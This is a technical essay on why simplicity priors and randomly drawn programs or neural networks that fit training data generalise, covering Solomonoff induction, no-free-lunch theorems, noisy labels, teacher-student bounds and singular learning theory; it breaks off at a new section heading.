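In a language with exactly one program for each function, summed and shortest-program complexity would be equal. Such languages, called Friedberg numberings, exist for functions that may give no output on some inputs. Wyeth suggested looking for one for hypotheses, but it is unknown whether one exists. No algorithm can translate all ordinary programs into such a language, because one could then decide whether two programs compute the same function by translating both and comparing. Such a language also can't allow dead code. If every N-bit text counts as a program, each function's share of the programs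 of a given length is zero at every length except one.

Markus Müller looked for a non-arbitrary way to choose the machine. The idea was that an unnatural machine should be hard for other machines to imitate. Müller considered a process in which random input makes one universal machine imitate another, which then imitates a third, and so on. If the process settled into fixed long-run frequencies, these would give every machine a natural weight. Müller proved that the process has no such frequencies on the set of all universal machines.

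The forum post *stationary algorithmic probability* argues briefly that a unique set of long-run frequencies is impossible under a symmetry condition. Relabelling the machines, for instance by permuting all their outputs in the same way, doesn't change how likely they are to imitate one another. The frequencies would therefore stay the same too, so each machine would be exactly as frequent as infinitely many relabelled versions of it. Infinitely many equal positive numbers can't add up to one, as frequencies must. The post calls the symmetry condition too strong, since a needlessly complicated machine shouldn't count as an equally good starting point. But dropping the condition requires some other reason to prefer one machine to another.

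### Is the preference for simplicity justified or built in?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Day mentions that some people have seen the coding theorem as a link between this principle and Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Lang derives a form of the razor from the assumption that our world comes from a uniformly random program. Rules with short codes then get more weight. But the derivation also assumes a particular machine, and a different machine can make different rules simple.

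Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for simplicity contributes to the success of Solomonoff's method. The method's main merit is that its predictions converge to the true probabilities for every computable source of data, and the proof requires only that each source has a positive weight. A prior that gave most of its weight to rules with million-bit codes, and a little to each of the others, would have the same guarantee. Preferring short codes does lower the limit on total error for rules with short codes, but it raises the limit for the rest. Whether that is an advantage depends on which rules the world follows.

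The guarantee also disappears in practice, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly and no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, one can construct a computable sequence on which it fails by always choosing a next symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Describing real learning methods as approximations to Solomonoff's doesn't favour one over another, because, as Sterkenburg points out, any computable method counts as an approximation for a suitable choice of universal machine and time limit. Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders of Solomonoff's method respond to its incomputability by using computable approximations, and to its dependence on the machine by pointing out that predictions converge in the long run. They can't use both answers together, because two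 computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

These doubts don't undermine the counting arguments. But counting can't show that the functions people want to learn have short programs on the machine in question. For a learner, the machine is the programming language or network layout it draws from, and a function that is simple in another language may need a long translation first.

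## Why would a random program that fits the data generalise?

Suppose the function we want to learn has a fairly short program in the language we draw from. Let p be the fraction of programs of the chosen length that compute this function. A learner draws programs of that length at random until one reproduces the labels of all m training examples, then uses that program on new cases. Researchers call this method guess and check, and call a program that reproduces every training label an interpolator.

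Call a program bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A random example exposes a bad program with probability greater than ε, so the program fits that example with probability below 1 − ε. If the examples are independent, it fits all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m. The bad programs can't make up more than the whole of the draw. Averaged over training sets, the share of programs that are both bad and fit the data is therefore at most

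(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

The programs that compute the true function always fit, so their share stays at p. The bad interpolators have a smaller expected share than this once

m > ln(1/p) / ε.

The length N of the drawn program affects the number of examples required only through p. If p stays the same as programs get longer, as the padding argument implies, drawing a million-bit program requires no more examples than drawing a 2,000-bit one.

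For p = 2^-1000 and ε = 0.05, ln(1/p) is 693 and the formula gives about 14,000 examples. The table uses the slightly tighter bound (1 − ε)^m. The true function's share is about 10^-301 in every row.

| Training examples m | Expected share of bad interpolators, at most | Relative to the true function's share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-22 | 10^279 |
| 10,000 | 10^-223 | 10^78 |
| 14,000 | 10^-312 | 10^-11 |
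| 15,000 | 10^-334 | 10^-33 |

With 1,000 examples, the bound allows bad interpolators to outnumber the correct programs by an enormous factor. The bound on the bad interpolators' share equals the correct programs' share when (1 − ε)^1000 = 2^-1000. This gives an error ε of one half, which is no better than tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions. The argument therefore gives no assurance that a random interpolator would do well with 1,000 examples, though it doesn't prove that one would do badly.

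### Programs that memorise

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that a lookup table can fit any data but tends to predict poorly. Long programs have room for very large tables, so one might expect tables to make up most of the programs that fit the data when N is large.

Consider yes-or-no functions of 20 bits. A program can consist of the instruction "answer from the table that follows" and a table with one bit for each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. Suppose the instruction takes 50 bits. If the m training inputs are all different, a fraction 2^-m of the tables have the right labels for them, so programs with fitting tables make up 2^-(50+m) of all programs of that length. A larger table wouldn't change this fraction, because each extra entry doubles both the number of fitting tables and the total number of programs.

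Memorising therefore takes one bit per example, while the true rule takes 1,000 bits however many examples there are. With 500 examples, the tables that fit the data outnumber the programs for the rule by a factor of 2^450. The numbers are equal at 950 examples, and with 1,500 the programs for the rule outnumber the tables by a factor of 2^550. In general, programs for the rule outnumber the tables once the rule's program is shorter than the instruction and the training labels together.

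The guarantee needs 14,000 examples because rules that are nearly right take much longer to eliminate than tables. Each new example rules out half of the remaining tables, but a rule that is wrong on only 5% of inputs has a 95% chance of fitting each example. Suppose such a rule has a program 100 bits shorter than the true rule's, so it starts with 2^100 times the share. Its chance of still fitting falls to 2^-100 after about 1,350 examples.

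14,000 examples are enough even in the least favourable language, where nearly all programs have an error just above 5%. In other languages, far fewer may be enough. For instance, a program that adds an exception for 5% of inputs to the true rule is usually longer than the rule alone, so it starts with a smaller share.

### A guarantee for a single draw

The calculation so far is about averages over training sets. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a version for one training set and one random interpolator. Their Lemma 3.2 states that if p is below 1/2, δ is below 1/5 and

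m > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε,

then the interpolator has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability covers both the choice of examples and the draw of the program. In the example above, a 99% guarantee takes about 14,200 examples.

Suppose the learner writes down its random programs before seeing any data, then tests them in order. A program for the true function turns up after about 1/p draws on average. That program always fits, so the learner stops there or earlier. In effect, the learner chooses from a list of about 1/p programs fixed before it sees the data, and the chance that some bad program on the list fits is at most about (1/p) × (1 − ε)^m. The search may take more draws than average, but a list ten times as long adds only ln 10, or 2.3, to the 693 in the numerator. The lemma describes what such a search would find, although no computer could make 10^301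 draws.

A corollary limits the fraction of programs fitting a given training set that can have high error. With 20,000 examples, programs with an error of 5% or more make up less than about 10^-22 of those that fit. The probability of drawing a training set for which this bound fails is similarly tiny.

The standard bound counts programs instead of weighing functions, and it requires many more examples. For programs of N bits, it requires (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, or about 14 million when N is a million and ε is 0.05. However, it covers every interpolator. The bound of Buzaglo and colleagues allows a small fraction of bad interpolators, so it gives no guarantee for a learner whose search method favours them.

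Whether a random program that fits the data generalises also depends on padding. Buzaglo and colleagues compare a language in which the machine ignores everything after the word END with one in which nothing may follow END. In the second language, if every valid program is equally likely and computes a different function, all functions are equally likely. The number of examples needed to generalise then grows with the maximum program length, even if the true function has a very short program.

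When weights are continuous, the number of examples needed can depend on a number of dimensions instead of a number of bits. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) proves, under assumptions about the model and data, that weights chosen at random from those that fit the data have zero generalisation error with probability one after a finite number of examples. If only one setting of the weights computes the true function, one more example than the number of weights is enough. If a larger set of settings computes it, the number of examples needed falls by the dimension of that set.

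*How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) studies models with far more parameters than examples and confirms a conjecture by Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney that a random interpolator's error concentrates around a typical value. Most interpolators therefore have about the same error, but that error need not be small.

### A random draw, the shortest program and the weighted average

Instead of drawing at random, a learner could choose the shortest program that fits. On a prefix-free machine, at most 2^K programs have K bits or fewer. If the true function has a K-bit program, the learner never has to consider a longer one, so it needs at most

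(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For K = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is just under 14,000, against 14,200 for the random draw. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Shortest Program Interpolation Learning*, credit the result for clean labels to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1987). A deliberate search for the shortest program therefore improves the guarantee very little. The search must also ignore padding. If the learner looked for the most probable text of exactly N bits, every text would be tied.

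Solomonoff's method doesn't choose a program at all, but averages over all those that have fitted so far. Let q_t be the probability it gives to the correct label of example t, which is the fraction of their weight that predicts this label. The programs that fit the first m examples then have a total weight of q₁ × q₂ × ... × q_m. This can't fall below p, because the programs for the true function always survive. Taking logarithms gives

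(−ln q₁) + (−ln q₂) + ... + (−ln q_m) ≤ ln(1/p).

The probability given to the wrong label, 1 − q, is never more than −ln q, so these probabilities add up to at most ln(1/p), however long the learning continues. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states this limit as K ln 2 for a sequence of complexity K. With p = 2^-1000, the total is at most 693, so the average over the first 14,000 examples is at most 5%. If the learner always answers with the more probable of two labels, each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so with this p it makes at most 1,000 mistakes.

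The weighted average is related to the random draw because 1 − q_t is also the chance that a random interpolator of the earlier examples gets example t wrong. A learner that draws a new interpolator before every example therefore makes, on average, at most 693 mistakes in total. This argument doesn't require the examples to be independent, or even randomly ordered.

If the examples aren't independent, however, the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, as Lattimore and Hutter point out. If a sequence consists of a million 0s and then only 1s, a predictor can be almost perfect for the first million steps and still be wrong at the switch. Someone who trains on a fixed set of examples and then gets no more feedback therefore needs the guarantee for independent examples.

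Solomonoff's bound also covers random sources. If a computable source μ generates the sequence, the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ) is the complexity of the source.

These bounds assume that the learner computes the average exactly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers learners that only approximate it. Let η be the learner's extra loss in bits, averaged over all sources according to their weights. For a source of weight w, the total squared error can be of order log(1/w) + η/w, and the second term can be very large when w is small.

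For example, suppose one source always prints a particular sequence, and the average gives the first 20 symbols of that sequence a probability of 2^-20. We can alter the predictor to guess 50:50 for the 1,048 steps after those symbols. This adds at most 0.001 bits to the average loss because the opening is so rare, but on that source the predictor makes 1,048 blind guesses. Li and Teng prove that errors of this size are possible for infinitely many sources, but that the extra error averaged over all sources is only of order η. A learner can therefore have an excellent average score and still fail on tasks that were rare in training. If no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, the error is of order log C + Cη.

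### If every function is equally likely

All three guarantees require the true function to have a reasonably large share. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give the example of someone who predicts, on three mornings, whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 rules for predicting each day from the days before it. Every rule is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history. So if all histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, including the rule that always predicts the opposite of the day before.

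If every function is equally likely, the training labels give no information about an unseen input. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for functions in general, and the earlier example with arithmetic modulo 19 is one case. The formula for random interpolators is consistent with this. With n possible inputs and yes-or-no labels, each function has a share of 2^-n. For an ε under one half, (1 − ε)^m falls below 2^-n only if m is greater than n, so the guarantee beats guessing only when there are more examples than possible inputs.

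Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that treating all functions as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is not a neutral starting point. Lattimore and Hutter similarly point out that, under this assumption, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. They show that at least one learner does better than guessing under Solomonoff's prior, but they call this result extremely weak because it covers only a fixed number of unseen inputs and the advantage may be small. They also note that all learners still perform equally well under some non-uniform priors.

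Experiments can partly test whether real problems favour simple functions. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) did this by using trained neural networks to compress labels. If a network gives the correct label probability q, a standard code can store that label in about −log₂ q bits. Adding the sizes of the compressed network and the decoding software to the total for all the labels gives an upper limit on the labels' complexity. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images, and for most of the data tables they tried, this limit was well below the size of a plain list of labels. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much, since the chance of saving even 100 bits is below 10^-29. They also found that networks designed for images could learn from tables with no spatial structure, on topics such as airline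 delays. This suggests that a preference for simplicity can be useful for very different kinds of data.

The amount of compression matters too. Manoj and Srebro prove that if a learner's programs fit m yes-or-no labels and have an average length of ℓ bits, their expected error is at most 1 − 2^(−ℓ/m). This limit is 50% when the average program is as long as the list of labels, 29% when it is half as long, and 6.7% when it is a tenth as long. The evidence also has a selection effect, because researchers tend to share data sets from which something can be learned.

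Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that many learning methods need a model as well as data, and that one can justify them only relative to that model. The guarantee for random interpolators is also relative to a model, in this case the programming language.

### Unrepresentative examples

The factor (1 − ε)^m also assumes that the training examples come from the same source as the new cases. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of what can happen when they don't, using the sixteen strings of four bits, each labelled with its first bit. Suppose the training set is the eight strings that start with 0. All their labels are 0, so the simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight strings. More examples from the same half would not help. A program that is wrong only on inputs outside the training source fits every training example, so the data leave its share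 unchanged. Only the prior can make such a program unlikely, and in this example the prior favours the wrong function.

If coin flips decide which strings go into the training set, the simplest function that fits is very likely the true one. Lattimore and Hutter caution that the choice of universal machine could change the result with so few strings, but this effect disappears with more than about a thousand. For training sets chosen this way, they prove that the simplest fitting function has an error of at most about 2K/m, where K is the complexity of the true labels given the inputs. This approximation holds when the training set is a small part of a large, simple set of inputs.

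### Wrong labels

If some training labels are wrong, the true function no longer fits the data. For example, if a random tenth of 14,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong, a program that fits them all must reproduce 1,400 errors in addition to the rule.

One way is to add a list of exceptions to the true rule. This would do almost no harm on new cases, since few of them would be on the list. But if it takes 30 bits to tell each input apart from the others, the list takes 42,000 bits. Manoj and Srebro found a much shorter program. It reverses the true rule's answer on a random-looking tenth of all possible inputs, in a pattern that happens to match the 1,400 errors. A random pattern of this kind matches all 14,000 labels with probability 2^(−m × H(0.1)), where

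H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

H(0.1) is 0.469, so a numbered collection of slightly more than 2^6,566 patterns is enough to contain a match. The program needs to store only the matching pattern's number, which takes about 6,600 bits. It would run for an extremely long time, because it has to search through possible collections for a suitable one, but only the program's length matters here.

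But the program also reverses the true function's answer on a tenth of new inputs. If a tenth of the new labels are also wrong, the program disagrees with them when either its answer or the label is reversed, but not both, which is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The true function disagrees with 10% of them. Manoj and Srebro prove that the error of the shortest program that fits every training label tends to 2L(1 − L) as the number of examples grows, where L is the rate of random label errors. The error gets no worse because encoding the wrong labels uses nearly all the program's bits beyond those for the rule itself. The remaining bits can hold almost no information about which inputs were in the training set, so the program must disagree with the true function about equally often inside and outside it.

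If label errors depend on the input, the proven limit rises to 1 − 2^−H(L), which is 28% for L = 0.1. Manoj and Srebro don't know whether the shortest program ever does that badly.

Random interpolators behave the same way in at least one kind of network. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose connection weights and unit outputs are all 0 or 1. A smaller network produces the labels, and some are then reversed at random. The smallest network that fits and a random network that fits both have errors that approach 2L(1 − L). Researchers call this tempered overfitting, because the error is worse than the best possible but better than guessing. The theorem requires at least 16 layers and more than about m^(3/4) units in most of them. For random networks, the total number of units must also be small compared with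 m, although the number of weights can be much larger than m.

Solomonoff's weighted average handles random label errors better than a single program that fits all the data, because its error bound also holds for random sources. Its probabilities approach the true ones, so if a tenth of the labels are wrong, it eventually gives the correct label a probability of about 90%. If it then always predicts the more probable label, its error rate approaches the minimum of 10%. Individual programs that fit all the data, including the wrong labels, predict the less probable label on different unseen inputs, so averaging cancels most of these errors.

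A learner that uses only one program can do better by not insisting on a perfect fit. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, consider a learner that minimises

λ × (program length) + (bits needed to say which training labels the program gets wrong).

As λ approaches zero, the learner fits every label if it can. For some priors, the error on new cases can approach 100%, even if the true function starts with a probability of 0.1 and very few labels are wrong. The 18% result therefore depends on a language that can express random-looking patterns in short programs. With λ = 1, the error can still approach 28% when a tenth of the labels are wrong. If λ grows in proportion to √m, the learner's error approaches that of the true function under any prior that gives the true function a positive probability,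 as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Buzaglo and colleagues similarly extend guess and check to accept the first program whose training error is below a set threshold. The number of examples in their guarantee grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

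## Does the argument hold for wider neural networks?

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function σ to the total. σ is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer's width is its number of neurons. Widening a network adds weights, much as lengthening a program adds bits, so we can ask whether a wide random network is less likely than a narrow one to compute a given function.

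### A small network inside a large one

Buzaglo and colleagues apply a version of the padding argument to wider networks. A narrow network, the teacher, produces the labels. The learner draws a wider network, the student, with the same number of layers. Every weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

Suppose there are 10 inputs, a single hidden layer between the inputs and the output, and one output whose sign gives the answer, yes or no. The teacher has 3 hidden neurons and the student has d. With Q = 16, each weight takes 4 bits. The student computes the teacher's function if three of its hidden neurons copy the teacher's and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. This fixes the 3 × 10 = 30 weights into the copies and all d outgoing weights. If p is the share of students that compute the teacher's function, then p is at least 16^-(30+d), or

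−log₂ p ≤ 4 × (30 + d) bits.

The other 10 × (d − 3) weights lead into silenced neurons, so they don't affect the network's output, like dead code in a program. The last column of the table applies the earlier guarantee for random interpolators, with 99% probability of an error below 5%.

| Student width | Bits in all the weights | Bound on −log₂ p | Training examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
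| 3 | 132 | 132 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 4,400 | 520 | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 44,000 | 4,120 | 57,000 |
| 10,000 | 440,000 | 40,120 | 556,000 |

Each extra neuron adds 11 weights, or 44 bits. Forty of these bits can take any value, but the other four must set the neuron's output weight to zero, because otherwise its output is added to the final sum. On a prefix-free machine, a single end mark disables everything after it. A network has no end mark, so each unwanted neuron has to be switched off separately, and the bound falls by four bits per neuron.

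The count assumes that the copies sit in three particular positions. If the teacher's neurons all differ, a student of width 100 has 970,200 ways to place the copies, which takes 20 bits off the bound. At width 1,000 the reduction is 30 bits, far too little to offset four bits per neuron.

### Deeper networks

For a network with several layers, write d_l for the width of the student's layer l and d*_l for the teacher's. Each neuron also has a bias, a constant that it adds to its weighted sum. The bound becomes

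−log₂ p ≤ log₂ Q × the sum over all layers of (d*_l × d_(l−1) + d*_l).

A copied neuron must have the right weight from every neuron in the layer below, including a weight of zero from each one that has no counterpart in the teacher. Each neuron without a counterpart therefore adds one weight that must be zero for every copied neuron in the next layer.

Many practical networks also multiply each neuron's weighted sum by an adjustable scale. If the scale and the bias are both zero and σ(0) = 0, the neuron outputs nothing, and the weights that leave it no longer matter. The cost of an unwanted neuron is then two numbers, however wide the teacher is:

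−log₂ p ≤ log₂ Q × the sum over all layers of (d*_l × d*_(l−1) + 2d_l).

For example, a teacher and a student might both have 10 inputs, 16 levels and two hidden layers, with 30 neurons per hidden layer in the teacher and 1,000 in the student. The student's weights take about 4 million bits and the teacher takes about 5,200. The first bound is about 125,000 bits and the second is about 21,000. With one hidden layer and one output, scaling doesn't help, because one outgoing weight is enough to silence a neuron.

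The same argument works for convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights at every position in an image. Channels, which are groups of neurons, take the place of single neurons. Buzaglo and colleagues worked out how small a teacher would have to be for the bound to match the real error of two image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. To match ResNet18's error of 30%, the teacher could have an eighth of that network's channels, or about 241,000 weights. To match ResNet50's error of 25%, it could have a twentieth of that network's channels, or about 159,000 weights. Both calculations assume two-bit weights. Nobody knows whether such teachers exist, and even if they do, training a small network directly might not find one.

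### Does the share really fall with width?

The bound counts only students that contain an exact copy of the teacher and have all their other neurons switched off. Other students may compute the same function with all their neurons active, so the true share of students that compute it could be much larger.

For networks with one hidden layer, the central limit theorem shows that the share need not keep falling. The output is a sum of d independent random contributions, one from each hidden neuron. If the distribution of outgoing weights is symmetric about zero, the outputs on any finite list of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution as d grows, apart from an overall scale that doesn't affect their signs. The share of students that give a particular list of answers therefore tends to a limit. This limit is positive for the teacher's answers if the teacher's output is never exactly zero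 on those inputs, because the teacher's output is a combination of the same kinds of contribution. The true share then levels off, while the bound keeps falling by a factor of 16 per neuron. The limit need not be close to 2^-132, the chance of drawing the teacher's own weights.

The plateau depends on the weight levels being symmetric around zero. One set of levels that Buzaglo and colleagues suggest runs from −Q/2 to Q/2 − 1, which for Q = 16 means from −8 to 7. The average weight is then −1/2, half a step below zero. ReLU neurons never output a negative number, so in a wide network the total tends to fall further below zero as neurons are added. Nearly every very wide student then outputs "no" for every input, and the share of any other function goes to zero.

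Theorems that cover deeper networks still depend on width, with one exception. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* applies its count of dimensions to networks with a smooth σ and exact, real-valued labels. In the example with 10 inputs and 3 teacher neurons, now with biases, 135 training examples are enough for zero error at width 100, and 1,035 at width 1,000. The exception is the deep linear network, in which σ returns its input unchanged. It needs at most one more example than the teacher has weights, however large the student is. But a linear network can compute only linear functions at any width, so widening it adds no wrong functions to rule out.

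In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider ReLU networks of any depth whose weights are real numbers drawn uniformly between −M and M. Exact copies of the teacher then have probability zero, so the count has to include students that are close to a copy. In each layer of such a student, some neurons have nearly the same weights as the teacher's. The extra neurons have biases close to −M, and their incoming weights from the copied neurons are close to zero, so the ReLU sets their output to zero. Their outgoing weights can therefore take any value.

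For a teacher of width w and depth d and a student of width W and depth D, a random interpolator's error is, with high probability, at most about

w × d × W × D / m,

apart from logarithmic factors. The number of weights grows as W²D, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights but only doubles this limit. Madhow and Wang also allow some labels to be wrong. If a fixed fraction of them are, the guaranteed error is roughly that fraction times W, again without the logarithms. At width 100, one wrong label in a hundred is already enough to make the guarantee uninformative. The theorem of Harel and colleagues for noisy labels has a similar restriction on the number of neurons.

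### Volumes instead of counts

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which replaces the count of copies with the volume of weight space where the loss is within t of the best possible. For small t, this volume shrinks like t^λ, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient.

Three tiny networks show how it works. Each has two weights, a and b, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the true function is always zero.

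| Network's output | Loss | Share with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax₁ + bx₂ | a² + b² | 0.0079% | 0.000079% | 1 |
| ax₁ (b is never used) | a² | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 |
| abx₁ | a²b² | 5.6% | 0.79% | 1/2 |

In the first network, both weights must be close to zero. In the second, b has no effect on the output, like dead code in a program. In the third, either weight can be anything as long as the other is small. The two lines of solutions cross at a singularity, the kind of point that gives the theory its name, and the crossing adds a logarithmic factor to the volume. Each halving of the permitted loss lowers the probability by about λ bits. If every weight matters independently, λ is half the number of weights. It is smaller for degenerate solutions, where the weights can change in some ways without affecting the output.

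The copying argument gives an upper limit on λ. In a smooth version of the width-100 student, copying the teacher constrains 130 weights and leaves the rest free, so λ is at most 65. If all 1,100 weights mattered independently, λ would be 550.

The amount of data determines which t is relevant. After m examples, a setting with excess loss t has lost a factor of about e^(−mt) in likelihood, so settings with t up to about 1/m are still competitive. They occupy a volume of about m^-λ, which costs λ log₂ m bits. For 10,000 examples, this is about 860 bits when λ is 65 and 7,300 bits when it is 550. Watanabe's theorem makes this precise. Let Z be the average probability that randomly drawn weights give to the labels. Under technical conditions,

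−ln Z = m × (loss of the best weights on the data) + λ ln m − (a term of order ln ln m) + a bounded error.

A learner that weights each network by how well it fits will therefore favour degenerate solutions. If two regions of weight space fit the data equally well, but one has a λ of 20 and the other 25, then after 10,000 examples the first is about 10^20 times as probable as the second. A degenerate solution can also be more probable for a while despite a slightly worse fit. If its loss is 0.01 higher per example and its λ is 5 lower, it remains more probable until about 4,200 examples.

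This preference prompted Bushnaq's question in *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*. According to singular learning theory, even a uniform prior over weights favours simple solutions, because more settings of the weights implement them. Padding similarly favours simple outputs under a uniform prior over programs. The analogy holds only to the extent that the network allows padding, and λ measures degeneracy in a particular network, not on a universal machine.

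### From volume to program length

A 2025 theorem by Einar Urdshals and colleagues, described in Troiani and Murfet's *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), connects the two measures. It concerns two-part codes, which first specify a setting of the weights and then use it to encode the data. If some setting gives the true distribution of the data, such a code needs only about λ log₂ m bits more than a code based on the true distribution. A degenerate solution takes fewer bits to describe because its weights need less precision.

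Troiani and Murfet use this idea to build a single program that imitates a random network. The program uses random bits to choose a region of weight space and prints one example drawn from the network at the region's centre. It shrinks the region before each new example. By the t-th example, the region is so small that the error in the logarithm of the example's probability is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, so the chance that the program prints any given data set is within a factor of about 5.2 of Z, however long the data set is.

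A universal machine can run this program after a fixed prefix, so the negative logarithm of the data's probability under Solomonoff's distribution is at most −ln Z plus a constant. The constant covers a description of the network's layout, which can be short even for a very wide network. Data that a network can explain with a small λ are therefore also probable under Solomonoff's distribution. The converse doesn't follow, because a universal machine may have a much shorter explanation that the network can't express.

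In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) turn programs into points in a continuous space. They take all Turing machines with a fixed number of states and symbols, and replace each entry in a machine's rules with a probability distribution over possible entries. A universal machine that simulates the rules draws a fresh sample whenever it reads an entry. With two symbols and three states, the space has 30 dimensions, and the ordinary machines are among its corners. The loss changes smoothly with the probabilities, so every machine that solves a task has a learning coefficient.

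How flat the loss is near a machine depends on how reading errors affect its answer. If misreading an entry never changes the answer, that entry can vary freely, as dead code can. The loss is also flatter around a machine that corrects its own errors, because a single misreading does no harm. So two machines can compute the same function but have different values of λ, and with enough data the learner favours the one with the lower value. Counting programs by function alone would miss this difference. Murfet and Troiani caution that other terms in the formula may matter a great deal for programs, and that with moderate amounts of data the learner can favour a wrong machine with a small λ over a correct one. They also fix the number of states and the running time, so their results don't show how a function's share changes as machines grow.

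### Deep learning as program synthesis

Program synthesis means searching for a program that fits given examples. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues that training a neural network is an efficient form of program synthesis that is biased towards simple programs. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each act on only a few inputs. The network's layout is like a configurable chip, and the weights configure it as a particular circuit. Networks with the same layout have the same number of weights, but dead neurons and other redundancy can make the circuit much smaller than the network.

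The most direct evidence comes from studies of the weights and neurons inside trained networks. One network learned to add two numbers modulo 113 from a fraction of the possible pairs. It first memorised the training pairs and did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Around the same time, its weights came to represent each number as a position on a circle, which let it add numbers by adding angles. In an image classifier, a neuron that responds to dog heads receives strong input from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

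These cases show that networks can learn algorithms, but not that they usually do, and Furman acknowledges that such clean results are very rare. Furman explains the lack of clear structure elsewhere by saying that researchers' tools don't match the way the network is organised, much as probing single transistors would reveal little about a computer's software. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Furman also uses the hypothesis to explain why larger networks generalise well: extra weights allow more complicated programs, but a bias towards simplicity makes the network less likely to learn them. The teacher-student bound implies a bias of this kind for random networks, whereas Furman assumes it for trained ones.

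A reader objected that every network is already a program, and that all networks with the same layout and precision have the same length, so the claim must really be about simple functions. Furman replied that training depends on the particular weights. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function can develop differently with further training, so the function alone doesn't fully describe what the network has learned. But no one has defined precisely which program a given setting of the weights implements. The weights can change continuously from implementing one program to implementing another, with no obvious point at which the first becomes the second. Furman hopes that singular learning theory will supply a definition, but warns against automatically treating a preference for low learning coefficients as a preference for simplicity, which would make the claim true by definition.

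Another objection is that the share of networks that compute a function doesn't settle whether training will reach one of them. A pseudorandom function looks random to any fast test, although a short program computes it. A large enough network can hold that program in its weights, so a random draw has some chance of producing it. Training that runs for a reasonable time can't find it from examples, because this would break the cryptography that depends on such functions. Parity is hard to learn for a different reason: training can take on the order of n^k steps to find which k of the n inputs the parity depends on. For n = 50 and k = 10, that is about 10^17 steps.

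### What a fixed network cannot express

An ordinary feedforward network runs each layer once and then stops, so it always gives an answer, like the logical formulas discussed earlier. But it accepts only inputs of a fixed size and can't compute for longer on a harder one. A commenter on Furman's post made the same point about Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, noting that a single circuit can't do everything a universal machine can. Furman agreed that the proper counterpart to such a machine is a family of circuits, one for each input size, together with a program that generates them.

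A narrow teacher is more limited still. With 10 inputs and 3 neurons in its first layer, its answer can depend on only three weighted sums of the inputs, so the inputs can change in seven independent directions without affecting it. Buzaglo and colleagues note that this matters less for images, which typically enter a convolutional network through three colour channels. More layers also help a narrow network represent complicated functions. Widening a shallow network is a poor substitute for adding layers, because some functions that a deep network computes with a modest number of neurons need exponentially many in a shallow one.

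Half of the comparison with a universal machine still holds in these limits. Functions that random networks often compute are also simple for a universal machine, because a short program can describe a network's layout and how to draw its weights. By the coding theorem, a yes-or-no function on finitely many inputs that a random network computes with probability p therefore has a program of at most about log₂(1/p) bits, plus the length of the layout's description and a constant.

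A function with a short program may still be rare among random networks, because a short program can take a long time to run. For example, a short program can take a 20-bit number n and return the nth binary digit of π, but it may need millions of steps to do so. The obvious networks for this function either store about a million digits or use separate neurons for all those steps. The share of random networks of a practical size that compute it could therefore be far below 2^-K, or zero if no network of that size can compute it. So having a short program does not guarantee that a random interpolator will learn the function.

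## Do trained networks resemble random networks that fit the data?

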